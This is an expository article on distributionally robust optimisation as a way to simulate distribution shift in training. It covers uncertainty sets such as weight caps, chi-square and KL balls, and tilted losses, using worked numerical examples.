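# Distributionally robust optimisation as a way to simulate distribution shift during training

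## What ordinary training assumes and what robust training changes

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a statistical model to perform acceptably when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. DRO considers a set of distributions close to the training one and looks for the model with the lowest average error on whichever of them is worst for that model. The size of the set, chosen by whoever trains the model, determines how large a change in the data the training simulates. The method came to machine learning from operations research, and it appeals most in fields such as medical diagnosis, credit scoring and speech recognition, where a good average can hide bad results for some of the people concerned.

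### Average loss and the i.i.d. assumption

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A training example $z$ is usually a pair: an input $x$, such as a recording of speech, and a label $y$, such as the words spoken in it. A loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on that example, and larger is worse. The examples come from some unknown distribution $P$, the training distribution. Ideally one would minimise the expected loss under $P$, but nobody can compute it without knowing $P$, so training minimises the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

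$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "risk" being the statistician's word for expected loss.

The i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") is the usual reason to expect that a low average loss on the training examples will carry over to new ones. Under this assumption, the training examples are independent draws from $P$, and the examples the model is later used on also come from $P$.

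The first claim makes the training average an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under $P$ for any $\theta$ fixed in advance, as Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Once training has chosen $\theta$ to make the average small, the average tends to underestimate that loss. This is overfitting, and it happens even when both claims hold. The expected loss under $P$ matters only if the second claim holds. If it doesn't, collecting more data from $P$ won't fix the problem, because the average still converges to the expected loss under the wrong distribution.

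Standard testing misses this failure because randomly splitting one dataset gives training and test sets with the same distribution. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data from a large American online retailer. The models predicted which customers would buy nothing more in the year after their first purchase, and were trained on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion; its earlier offers had never exceeded 20% off. Performance was measured as the probability that a model ranks a random customer who left above a random one who stayed, where guessing scores 0.5. On customers who arrived from October 2013 to February 2014, this fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a decision-tree-based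 model. The paper describes this as a 7% drop, but measured from 0.5, the neural network lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The promotion may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups of customers also arrived at least a year apart.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

Most DRO for distribution shift keeps the first claim and drops only the second. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, still treat the training examples as independent draws from $P$. They no longer require the test distribution, call it $Q$, to equal $P$. They require only that $Q$ lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(P)$ of distributions near $P$ (many authors write "ambiguity set"), and they solve

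$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Since $P$ is unknown, the computation puts the empirical distribution in its place, with probability $1/n$ on each training example.

The formula can be read as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks $\theta$, and the adversary then picks, from the uncertainty set, the test distribution on which that model does worst. Anticipating this, the learner chooses the $\theta$ whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. The adversary is only a device for finding the worst case, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call its half of the problem "nature's subproblem" in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The order of moves matters because different models can have different worst distributions. If the set contains only the empirical distribution, the adversary has no choice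 and the objective reduces to ERM.

In return, the learner gets a bound on the expected test loss. If the real test distribution lies in the set, that loss cannot exceed the worst-case value, and no other choice of $\theta$ gives a smaller bound of this kind. With a finite sample, this holds only up to estimation error. The bound does not cover shifts outside the set. ERM may do better on a shift inside the set that is not the worst one, and Duchi and Namkoong concede that their formulation does not by itself guarantee an improvement there.

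The same formula can also protect against overfitting when there is no distribution shift, a use that is easy to confuse with this one. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, point out that if the set around the empirical distribution is large enough to contain $P$, the bound also covers new draws from $P$. The set can shrink as data accumulate if the goal is to prevent overfitting, but Duchi and Namkoong stress that it has to keep its size if the goal is to handle distribution shift, because more examples from $P$ give no information about how far future data will depart from $P$.

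### Shift as a change of weights

Suppose that $Q$ produces the same examples as $P$ but in different proportions. Write $L(z) = Q(z)/P(z)$ for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the example $z$ is under $Q$ than under $P$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(\theta;z) = \sum_z P(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,\ell(\theta;z) = \mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell].$$

For a $Q$ that reweights the training set, the expected loss under $Q$ is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$, where the weights $L_i$ are never negative and average 1. Simulating a new test distribution this way therefore requires only one weight per example and no new data.

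In a hypothetical speech recogniser's training data, 90% of recordings have a common accent, with average loss 0.2, and 10% have a rarer accent, with average loss 1.0. The overall average loss is 0.28. The recogniser is then used in a region where 30% of speakers have the rarer accent. Reweighting the training recordings to match this region gives those with the rarer accent a weight of $0.3/0.1 = 3$ and the others a weight of $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. The weighted average loss is $0.9 \times 0.78 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 3 \times 1.0 = 0.44$, the same as the direct average over the new population, $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.0$.

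An adversary with no limits would put all the weight on the single worst recording in the dataset, and the learner would train only on that recording. The uncertainty set prevents this by limiting how far the weights can move from 1.

There is one thing that weights cannot do, however generous the limit. An accent that nobody in the training data speaks has no examples to multiply, so no reweighting will make it appear. (Uncertainty sets built on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move, do allow unseen examples.)

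### When the target is known

When the target distribution is known, weighting training examples to imitate it is a standard technique called importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed for shifts in the input in 2000. The weight is the ratio of the test density to the training density. Kimura and Hino derive the identity above for this case, showing that the expected value of the weighted training loss is the test loss. A firm that knows 30% of speakers in its new market have the rarer accent can set the weights to 3 and 0.78 and train. DRO is for a firm that does not know where it will be selling. Duchi and Namkoong describe it as importance weighting that has no known target and does not need even unlabelled data from the place of use. Importance weights stay fixed throughout training, whereas DRO's worst-case weights depend on $\theta$ and have to be updated as the model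 changes.

Even when the target is known, the ratio usually has to be estimated from samples of both distributions. This problem is still open. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) develops error theory for continuous labels, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with ratios that have no upper limit. Large ratios are the main practical problem. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) reports that they can let a few training examples, or even one, determine the predictor. It also notes that the usual error bounds require the squared ratio to have a finite average under the training distribution, which is often not the case in practice.

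Two of the remedies that Kimura and Hino list accept some bias for the sake of stability. Shimodaira's own is to raise the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM. Another uses the weight

$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{train}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. A ceiling on the weights also defines one of the simplest uncertainty sets in DRO. In importance weighting the ceiling tames a bad estimate; in DRO it sets the size of the shift.

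### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the terms covariate shift, label shift and concept shift for both images and text. A fourth term, subpopulation shift, applies to data that fall into groups.

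| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | The weight $L$ depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | the input |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | the label |
| Subpopulation shift | the share of each group | the distribution within each group | the group |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | input and label together |

The last column follows from the factorisation, because whatever stays the same cancels in the ratio.

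*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but an image of a pedestrian should still be labelled as one. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives an example of label shift in which prevention makes an infection rarer, but infected patients show the same clinical signs as before. The speech recogniser in its new region is an example of subpopulation shift.

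Concept shift is a change in the relationship between input and label, as in the retailer example. Before the promotion, large discounts by email were associated with a higher chance that the customer would leave, and afterwards with a lower one. Duan and colleagues inferred this from how much each input contributed to the predictions of two separately trained models, so it is evidence about what the models learned and only indirectly about the customers. Real shifts often combine several of the types in the table, and here the mix of customers had changed too.

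A DRO adversary that can reweight whole examples $(x, y)$ is not limited to one kind of shift, which is useful when nobody knows which kind is coming. Duchi and Namkoong call their formulation more conservative than most methods for known targets, because it prepares for joint changes in inputs and labels. Even so, it covers concept shift only partially. The adversary can make customers who received a large discount and stayed common if the training data include some, but if every customer with a large discount left, no set of weights will reverse that pattern. Similarly, reweighting cannot add night-time images to a dataset that has none.

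### Origins, and a neighbour with a similar name

The worst-case criterion comes from minimax decision theory, which Abraham Wald and others had established by the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied it to a set of distributions, asking how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Delage and Ye (2010) is the best-known later work that defines the set by moments. Kuhn and colleagues criticise such sets for always including implausible distributions, since very different distributions can share the same moments. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) instead used all distributions within an adjustable radius of the empirical one, measured by a chosen divergence, and much of the machine-learning work adopted this form.

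The phrase "distributional robustness" comes from a different field, robust statistics, where Peter Huber coined it in 1981. Robust statistics deals with corrupted training data. In Huber's 1964 contamination model, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the draws comes from an arbitrary distribution $H$, so the sample follows $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon H$, and the task is to recover what one would have learned from $P$.

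Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference between the two approaches to timing. In DRO the distribution changes after the learner has decided, so the learner prepares for the worst case. In robust statistics the data are already corrupted when the statistician receives them, so the statistician can be optimistic and look for the most favourable plausible correction, which replaces the inner maximum with a minimum. They cite a result of Jiang and Xie in which optimistic weights of this kind turn the estimate of a mean into the median, which extreme values hardly affect.

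DRO and robust statistics relax different parts of the i.i.d. assumption. DRO allows for data in use to follow a different distribution from the training data, while robust statistics allows for some training examples to be corrupt. They therefore treat a recording with a very high loss in opposite ways. DRO raises its weight because there may be more like it in use, whereas robust statistics lowers its weight or discards it as a probable error. The loss alone is not enough to tell whether the speaker has a rare accent or somebody typed the wrong transcript.

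## How a limit on example weights sets the size of the simulated shift

Suppose a speech recogniser, partway through training, has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 on five equally likely recordings. The average loss is 0.6. An adversary free to choose any weights would raise it to 2.0 by putting all the weight on the last recording. The uncertainty sets in this section fall between these two extremes and restrict the weights in different ways. A looser restriction allows a larger simulated shift. The calculations hold the model fixed and find the weights in each set that give the highest weighted average loss.

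### A cap on each weight

The simplest restriction is a weight cap $w$, which prevents any example from counting for more than $w$ times its share of the training data. Each weight $L_i$ then lies between 0 and $w$, and the weights still average 1. To maximise the loss, the adversary raises the weight of the hardest example to the cap, then that of the next hardest, and so on until the total weight runs out. With five examples the total weight is 5, so at $w = 2$ the recordings with losses 2.0 and 0.4 get a weight of 2 each, the one with loss 0.3 gets the remaining 1, and the worst-case loss is $(2 \times 2.0 + 2 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.3)/5 = 1.02$.

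| Cap $w$ | Weight on 0.1 | on 0.2 | on 0.3 | on 0.4 | on 2.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

The worst-case loss is the average over the hardest $1/w$ of the data. At $w = 2.5$ that means the hardest two recordings out of five, and at $w = 2$ the hardest two and a half. Finance has long used this quantity to describe a portfolio's worst outcomes, under the name conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha = 1/w$. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it both as a maximum over capped weights and as a minimum over a single number $\eta$:

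$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^n (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

It takes one line to see why the two forms agree. Because the weights average 1, subtracting $\eta$ from every loss and adding it back changes nothing, so for any permitted weights and any $\eta$

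$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i \ell_i = \eta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i(\ell_i - \eta) \le \eta + \frac{w}{n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+ .$$

The two sides are equal when every example with a loss above $\eta$ has weight $w$, every example with a loss below $\eta$ has weight 0, and an example with a loss of exactly $\eta$ takes the remaining weight. At $w = 2$ the threshold $\eta$ is 0.3. Two losses exceed it, by 0.1 and 1.7, so the formula again gives $0.3 + 2 \times 1.8/5 = 1.02$. The second form is useful because it has no adversary, so the learner can minimise over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, as in an ordinary training problem with one extra parameter.

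As Duchi and Namkoong point out, the set with cap $1/\alpha$ consists of exactly those subpopulations, whether of people or recordings, that make up at least $\alpha$ of the data. If a subpopulation $Q$ makes up a share $\beta$ of the training distribution, then $P = \beta Q + (1-\beta)Q'$, where $Q'$ is the distribution of the rest. Since $\beta Q(z)$ cannot exceed $P(z)$, the likelihood ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$ cannot exceed $1/\beta$. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, subtracting $\alpha Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative probabilities, so $Q$ is a component of $P$ with share $\alpha$.

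The cap is the easiest setting to explain to somebody outside the field, because whoever trains the model only has to choose the smallest share of the population to protect. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) consider cases such as American lenders, which the law mostly forbids from asking applicants about race. Such a lender cannot measure the model's loss on each racial group, but it can train the model to minimise the worst average loss among all groups above a chosen size.

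Changing $\alpha$ also moves the fitted model predictably. Duchi and Namkoong analyse a case where the data come from several groups, each scattered around its own centre, and the task is to choose one point, with squared distance to the data as the loss. At $\alpha = 1$ the answer is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the answer approaches the point that minimises the distance to the farthest centre. If 90% of the data lie around 0 and 10% around 10, the estimate moves from 1 towards 5, even though the procedure uses no group labels.

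### The chi-square ball and the variance

A cap restricts only the largest weight. Below it the adversary may do as it likes, and so at $w = 2.5$ it gives the recordings with losses 0.4 and 2.0 the same weight and discards the other three. An f-divergence measures the whole pattern of weights instead. It is the average of some function of the likelihood ratio,

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)],$$

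where $f$ is convex (it curves upwards) and $f(1) = 0$, so that leaving the weights alone costs nothing. The uncertainty set is a ball around $P$, meaning all the distributions with a divergence of at most $\rho$, the radius.

With $f(t) = \frac12(t-1)^2$ this is the chi-square divergence, half the mean squared deviation of the ratio from 1. The worst case has a neat closed form, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive as follows. Write each weight as $L_i = 1 + d_i$, where the $d_i$ average 0, and let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss. Then

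$$\frac1n\sum_i L_i\ell_i = \bar\ell + \frac1n\sum_i d_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i d_i^2}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} \le \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last one uses the radius, which limits the mean of $d_i^2$ to $2\rho$. The bound is reached when $d_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$, which gives the weights

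$$L_i = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell).$$

The five losses have a variance of 0.5, so the worst-case loss is $0.6 + \sqrt\rho$. At $\rho = 0.25$, the weights are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 2.4, in order of increasing loss, and the worst-case loss is 1.1. At $\rho = 1$, the weights are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.8, and the worst-case loss is 1.6.

The formula is exact up to $\rho = 1$, where the weight of the easiest recording reaches 0. A larger radius would require a negative weight, so the adversary drops that recording and redistributes the weight among the rest. By $\rho = 1.5$ it has dropped the next one too, and the worst case is 1.82, slightly below the formula's value. At $\rho = 2$ all the weight is on the hardest recording, and the loss is 2.0. In general the formula is exact up to $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(\ell)/\big(2(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2\big)$, where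 $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss. Beyond that it overstates the worst case. Duchi and Namkoong show that the error is at most $2M\rho$, where $M$ is the range of the losses, but this bound is useful only for small radii.

Within limits, training against a chi-square ball is the same as training on the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. One could add this penalty directly, but the penalised objective is generally not convex in $\theta$ even when the loss is, so an optimiser can get stuck in a local minimum. Duchi and Namkoong plot a small example, with the loss $|\theta - X|$ and $X$ equally likely to be any whole number from $-2$ to $2$, in which the standard deviation has several local minima. The robust objective is convex whenever the loss is, because it is the maximum of a collection of convex functions. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes,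 however, that the direct penalty is also convex if the loss is linear in the quantity being chosen, as in Markowitz's problem of dividing money between investments.

The same paper describes a second difference, which is that the robust objective penalises only downside risk. For the five losses at $\rho = 1.5$, the variance formula would give the easiest recording a weight of about $-0.22$. A learner minimising that formula could improve its score by transcribing the recording worse, since the recording's loss would then be closer to the mean. The robust weights cannot go below 0, so making one prediction worse while leaving the others alone never helps.

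Papers define the radius differently, so a value copied from one paper to another may need converting. Kuhn and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half used here, as does the software library that *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, so a radius of 2 on their scale is a radius of 1 here. The 2016 paper on variance writes its radius as $\rho/n$, so readers need to divide its $\rho$ by the number of examples, $n$, before comparing it with a radius from another paper.

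### The KL ball and exponential weights

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$. Since the ratio averages 1 under $P$, the divergence reduces to $\mathbb{E}_P[L\log L]$, which is the average of $\log L$ under the shifted distribution $Q$. It is easiest to find the worst weights by letting the adversary choose any distribution it likes but charging it $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence. With $q_i = L_i/n$ for the probability of example $i$, the adversary maximises

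$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i - \lambda\sum_i q_i\log(n q_i).$$

Suppose that it moves a sliver of probability from example $j$ to example $i$. The gain in loss is proportional to $\ell_i - \ell_j$, and the extra charge is proportional to $\lambda(\log q_i - \log q_j)$. At the optimum the two must balance, or the adversary would move more. Hence $q_i/q_j = e^{(\ell_i - \ell_j)/\lambda}$, and the weights are exponential in the loss:

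$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

Physicists and machine-learning researchers call $\lambda$ a temperature. A high temperature leaves the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the hardest examples. At temperature 1, the hardest of the five recordings gets about 0.59 of the total weight, compared with 0.2 under ERM.

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Share of weight on the hardest recording | Worst-case loss | KL divergence |
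|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.81 | 1.11 |

Read from right to left, the table gives the answer for a fixed radius. A KL ball with $\rho = 0.36$ has the same worst-case weights on these losses as temperature 1 does. To train with a fixed radius, one looks for the temperature at which the divergence equals $\rho$, and the worst case over the ball is

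$$\min_{\lambda > 0}\left\{\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big) + \lambda\rho\right\}.$$

How the three kinds of set spread the weight is clearest if each is sized to give the same worst-case loss, here 1.2:

| Set | Weight on 0.1 | on 0.2 | on 0.3 | on 0.4 | on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, $w = 2.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chi-square, $\rho = 0.36$ | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.68 |
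| KL, $\rho \approx 0.28$ | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2.70 |

With the weights in the first row, a learner has no incentive to keep its losses on the three easy recordings low until those losses reach the threshold. In the other two rows it always has some incentive, because those recordings keep about half of their ordinary weight. The worst-case loss of 1.2 doesn't reflect this difference, so worst-case loss alone is a poor basis for comparing two robust methods.

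### A fixed radius or a fixed penalty

Fixing the temperature and letting the radius float is a method in its own right. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, call it tilted empirical risk minimisation, or tilted ERM, and write the objective as

$$\tilde R(t;\theta) = \frac1t\log\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\right).$$

With $t = 1/\lambda$, the tilted loss $\tilde R(t;\theta)$ equals the value the penalised adversary obtains, which is the reweighted loss minus $\lambda$ times the divergence. On the five losses at $t = 1$, this is $1.28 - 0.36 = 0.92$. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to quantum optimisation, gives the same identity and notes that the quantity is called the entropic risk measure in finance. The expected loss under any reweighting $Q$ is at most $\tilde R(t;\theta)$ plus $\lambda$ times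 the divergence of $Q$. The tilted loss of 0.92 is not itself a bound on the loss after a shift, because it is smaller than the expected loss under its own worst weights, which is 1.28.

Li and colleagues show that $t \to 0$ gives ERM and $t \to \infty$ gives the largest single loss. Positive values of $t$ correspond to DRO. They also allow negative values, which correspond to robust statistics and which no uncertainty set of the usual kind can reproduce. At $t = -1$, the hardest of the five recordings gets only 0.04 of the weight, so the learner largely stops fitting it. In their example of locating the centre of a cloud of points with some outliers, $t = 0$ gives the mean, and a suitable negative $t$ gives approximately the geometric median, which the outliers hardly affect.

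For given losses, every fixed temperature corresponds to some radius, but that radius can change as the losses change during training. If all five losses double, temperature 1 puts 0.89 of the weight on the hardest recording, up from 0.59. If they all shrink to a tenth of their original values, its share falls to 0.23, and training is close to ERM. A fixed radius gives the same weights in all three cases, because multiplying every loss by the same positive constant does not change which permitted distribution is worst. A fixed temperature therefore simulates a milder shift as the model improves, while a fixed radius keeps simulating the same shift as long as the losses differ at all. This makes the radius more meaningful for deciding how large a shift to prepare for.

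Levy and colleagues treat the chi-square ball and the chi-square penalty as separate objectives. While no weight reaches 0, the ball adds $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$ to the average loss, and the penalty adds $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda)$. Because the penalty's term is proportional to the variance rather than the standard deviation, the penalised version reacts more strongly to changes in the scale of the losses. Levy and colleagues also combine a weight cap with a KL penalty. The weights then rise exponentially with the loss until they hit the cap, which smooths out the abrupt jump at the threshold in plain CVaR.

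### One family for all three

Duchi and Namkoong place these sets in a single family of divergences, named after the statisticians Noel Cressie and Timothy Read, with an exponent $k$:

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Setting $k = 2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. Because the weights average 1, a ball of radius $\rho$ amounts to a limit on the average of $L^k$, namely

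$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^k]^{1/k} \le c_k(\rho), \qquad c_k(\rho) = \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}.$$

For $k$ above 1, Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case loss is

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta + c_k(\rho)\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

This is known as the dual form, since it replaces the adversary's maximum with a minimum. It has the same shape as the CVaR formula, with a threshold $\eta$ above which losses matter, but the excesses over the threshold are raised to a power before averaging, so a large excess counts more than in proportion to its size. For the five losses with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, the threshold is 0.1, $c_2 = \sqrt3$ and the mean squared excess is 0.75, so the total is $0.1 + \sqrt{3 \times 0.75} = 1.6$, as before.

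The exponent $k$ determines how an example's weight rises with its loss. In the worst case, the weight $L$ is proportional to $(\ell - \eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$. Above the threshold $\eta$, it grows in proportion to the excess loss $\ell - \eta$ when $k = 2$, as the square of the excess when $k = 1.5$, and as its cube root when $k = 4$. As $k$ approaches 1, the growth becomes exponential, which matches the KL case. As $k$ goes to infinity, the weight approaches the on-or-off pattern produced by a cap. A smaller $k$ therefore lets the adversary concentrate more of the weight on a few extreme examples instead of spreading it over many.

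In the second limit, if the radius is held fixed, $c_k(\rho)$ tends to 1 as $k$ grows, and the objective goes back to ERM. To reach CVaR with cap $w$, the radius has to grow with $k$ so that $c_k(\rho)$ tends to $w$. Duchi and colleagues avoid having to adjust the radius by measuring distance with the Rényi divergence, $\frac{1}{k-1}\log\mathbb{E}_P[L^k]$. If $\Delta$ is the largest value allowed, the factor in front of the average becomes $e^{\Delta(k-1)/k}$, which tends to $e^\Delta$, so the cap is $w = e^\Delta$.

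A small $k$ requires more data because it makes the objective depend on the most extreme losses, and any sample contains few of those. In Duchi and Namkoong's analysis, the gap between the fitted model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, like $n^{-1/2}$ for $k = 2$ and like $n^{-1/3}$ for $k = 1.5$. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many examples for $k = 2$ and eight times as many for $k = 1.5$. They prove lower bounds that match these rates. For KL, the worst case under $P$ may be infinite if very large losses are not rare enough.

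The choice of f-divergence matters little when the radius is small. Kuhn and colleagues observe that most f-divergences are close to chi-square when the weights are close to 1, so a small ball defined by almost any of them acts as a penalty on the variance. The Cressie–Read functions all have the same curvature at $t = 1$, so for the same small $\rho$ they all give approximately $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. On the five losses, $\rho = 0.08$ gives about 0.88 with chi-square and 0.91 with KL. The gap is wider at $\rho = 1.11$, where they give 1.65 and 1.81.

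### From a group's share to a radius

Few people have an intuition for a KL radius of 1.6. The share of a group is easier to think about, and there is a simple route from one to the other. Suppose that a group makes up a share $p$ of the training data and that in use it makes up everything. Each of its members then has weight $1/p$ and everybody else has weight 0. Under the weight cap this requires $w \ge 1/p$. The chi-square divergence of the shift is

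$$\frac12\left[p\Big(\frac1p - 1\Big)^2 + (1-p)\right] = \frac12\Big(\frac1p - 1\Big),$$

and its KL divergence is the average of $\log(1/p)$ over the group, which is just $\log(1/p)$. For other exponents the radius is $(p^{1-k} - 1)/(k(k-1))$. On the Rényi scale it is $\log(1/p)$ whatever the exponent.

| Share $p$ of the group | Cap $w$ | Chi-square $\rho$ | KL $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
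| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 4.61 |

A KL ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ contains every subpopulation with a share of $\alpha$ or more, so the worst case over the ball is never below CVaR at level $\alpha$. In finance, this worst case is called the entropic value at risk.

The shift to prepare for is often milder. In the earlier example, speakers with the rarer accent went from 10% of the training recordings to 30% of the users, with weights of 3 and 0.78. To include this shift, the set needs a weight cap of at least 3, a chi-square radius of at least 0.22, or a KL radius of at least 0.15. These are all much smaller than the table's values for a 10% group, but not by the same factor. A cap of 3 lets the rarer accent triple its share, but it also lets any third of the recordings become the whole population. The chi-square ball of radius 0.22 allows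 a whole-population shift only to groups that make up at least about 69% of the data. If the expected change is a moderate rise in several small groups, a divergence therefore describes it more tightly than a cap.

### What else is in the set

The conversion works in one direction only. A ball large enough to contain every subset that makes up a fifth of the data also contains many other distributions, and the adversary can pick those too. With a cap of 5, a group with a 1% share can grow to at most 5% of the population. The same group can reach 21% in the chi-square ball with $\rho = 2$ and about 50% in the KL ball with $\rho = 1.61$, although the table lists all three sets as equivalent for $p = 0.2$. Someone who converts a 20% share into a KL radius is therefore also training for a shift in which a 1% group grows to about half the data.

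Duchi and Namkoong describe the worst case over any of these balls as the worst mixture of CVaRs. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over subpopulation sizes from those the ball permits, a size is drawn from it, and the model faces the hardest subpopulation of that size. They call connecting the radius precisely to a single subpopulation size "challenging". Of these parameters, only the weight cap corresponds exactly to one size.

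Even with the cap, a "subpopulation" can be any sufficiently large collection of examples, including one whose members share nothing except that the model happened to get them wrong. Suppose the labels are so noisy that the loss on every input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Any group defined by its inputs, such as speakers from one region, then has an expected loss of 0.5. An adversary with $w = 2$ can put all the weight on the half of the examples with loss 1, so the worst-case loss is 1.0. Changing only the mix of inputs would leave the expected loss at 0.5.

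Duchi and colleagues liken this to gerrymandering, and their remedy is to let the adversary reweight inputs only. In the CVaR formula they replace the loss on each example with the expected loss given its input:

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \eta\big)_+\Big]\right\}.$$

In the noisy example this gives 0.5. The value is never larger than the ordinary CVaR, and the two are equal when the input determines the label. Computing the inner expectation directly requires several labels for the same input, but most datasets have only one, so it has to be estimated by assuming that similar inputs have similar expected losses. The method also assumes that the relation between input and label is the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues doubt this for data such as criminal records, where unrecorded circumstances like income affect who reoffends,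 and they extend the method to allow for some such differences. Letting the adversary reweight whole examples requires neither assumption, which is the argument for doing so even though the resulting estimate can be more pessimistic.

### No weight can create an example

The most extreme reweighting of $n$ training examples puts all the weight on one of them. The adversary can do this once $w$ reaches $n$, the chi-square radius reaches $(n-1)/2$, or the KL radius reaches $\log n$, which is only 13.8 for a million examples. Increasing the limit or radius further leaves the worst-case loss at the largest loss in the training data, which is 2.0 for the five recordings. If the recogniser would have a loss of 6 on an accent that none of the five speakers has, no choice of weight limit or radius will reveal it.

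If $P(z) = 0$, any $Q$ that gives $z$ positive probability has an infinite likelihood ratio there, which exceeds any cap and makes the chi-square and KL divergences infinite. Duchi and Namkoong note that when the empirical distribution stands in for $P$ during training, the ball therefore contains only distributions that put all their probability on the training sample.

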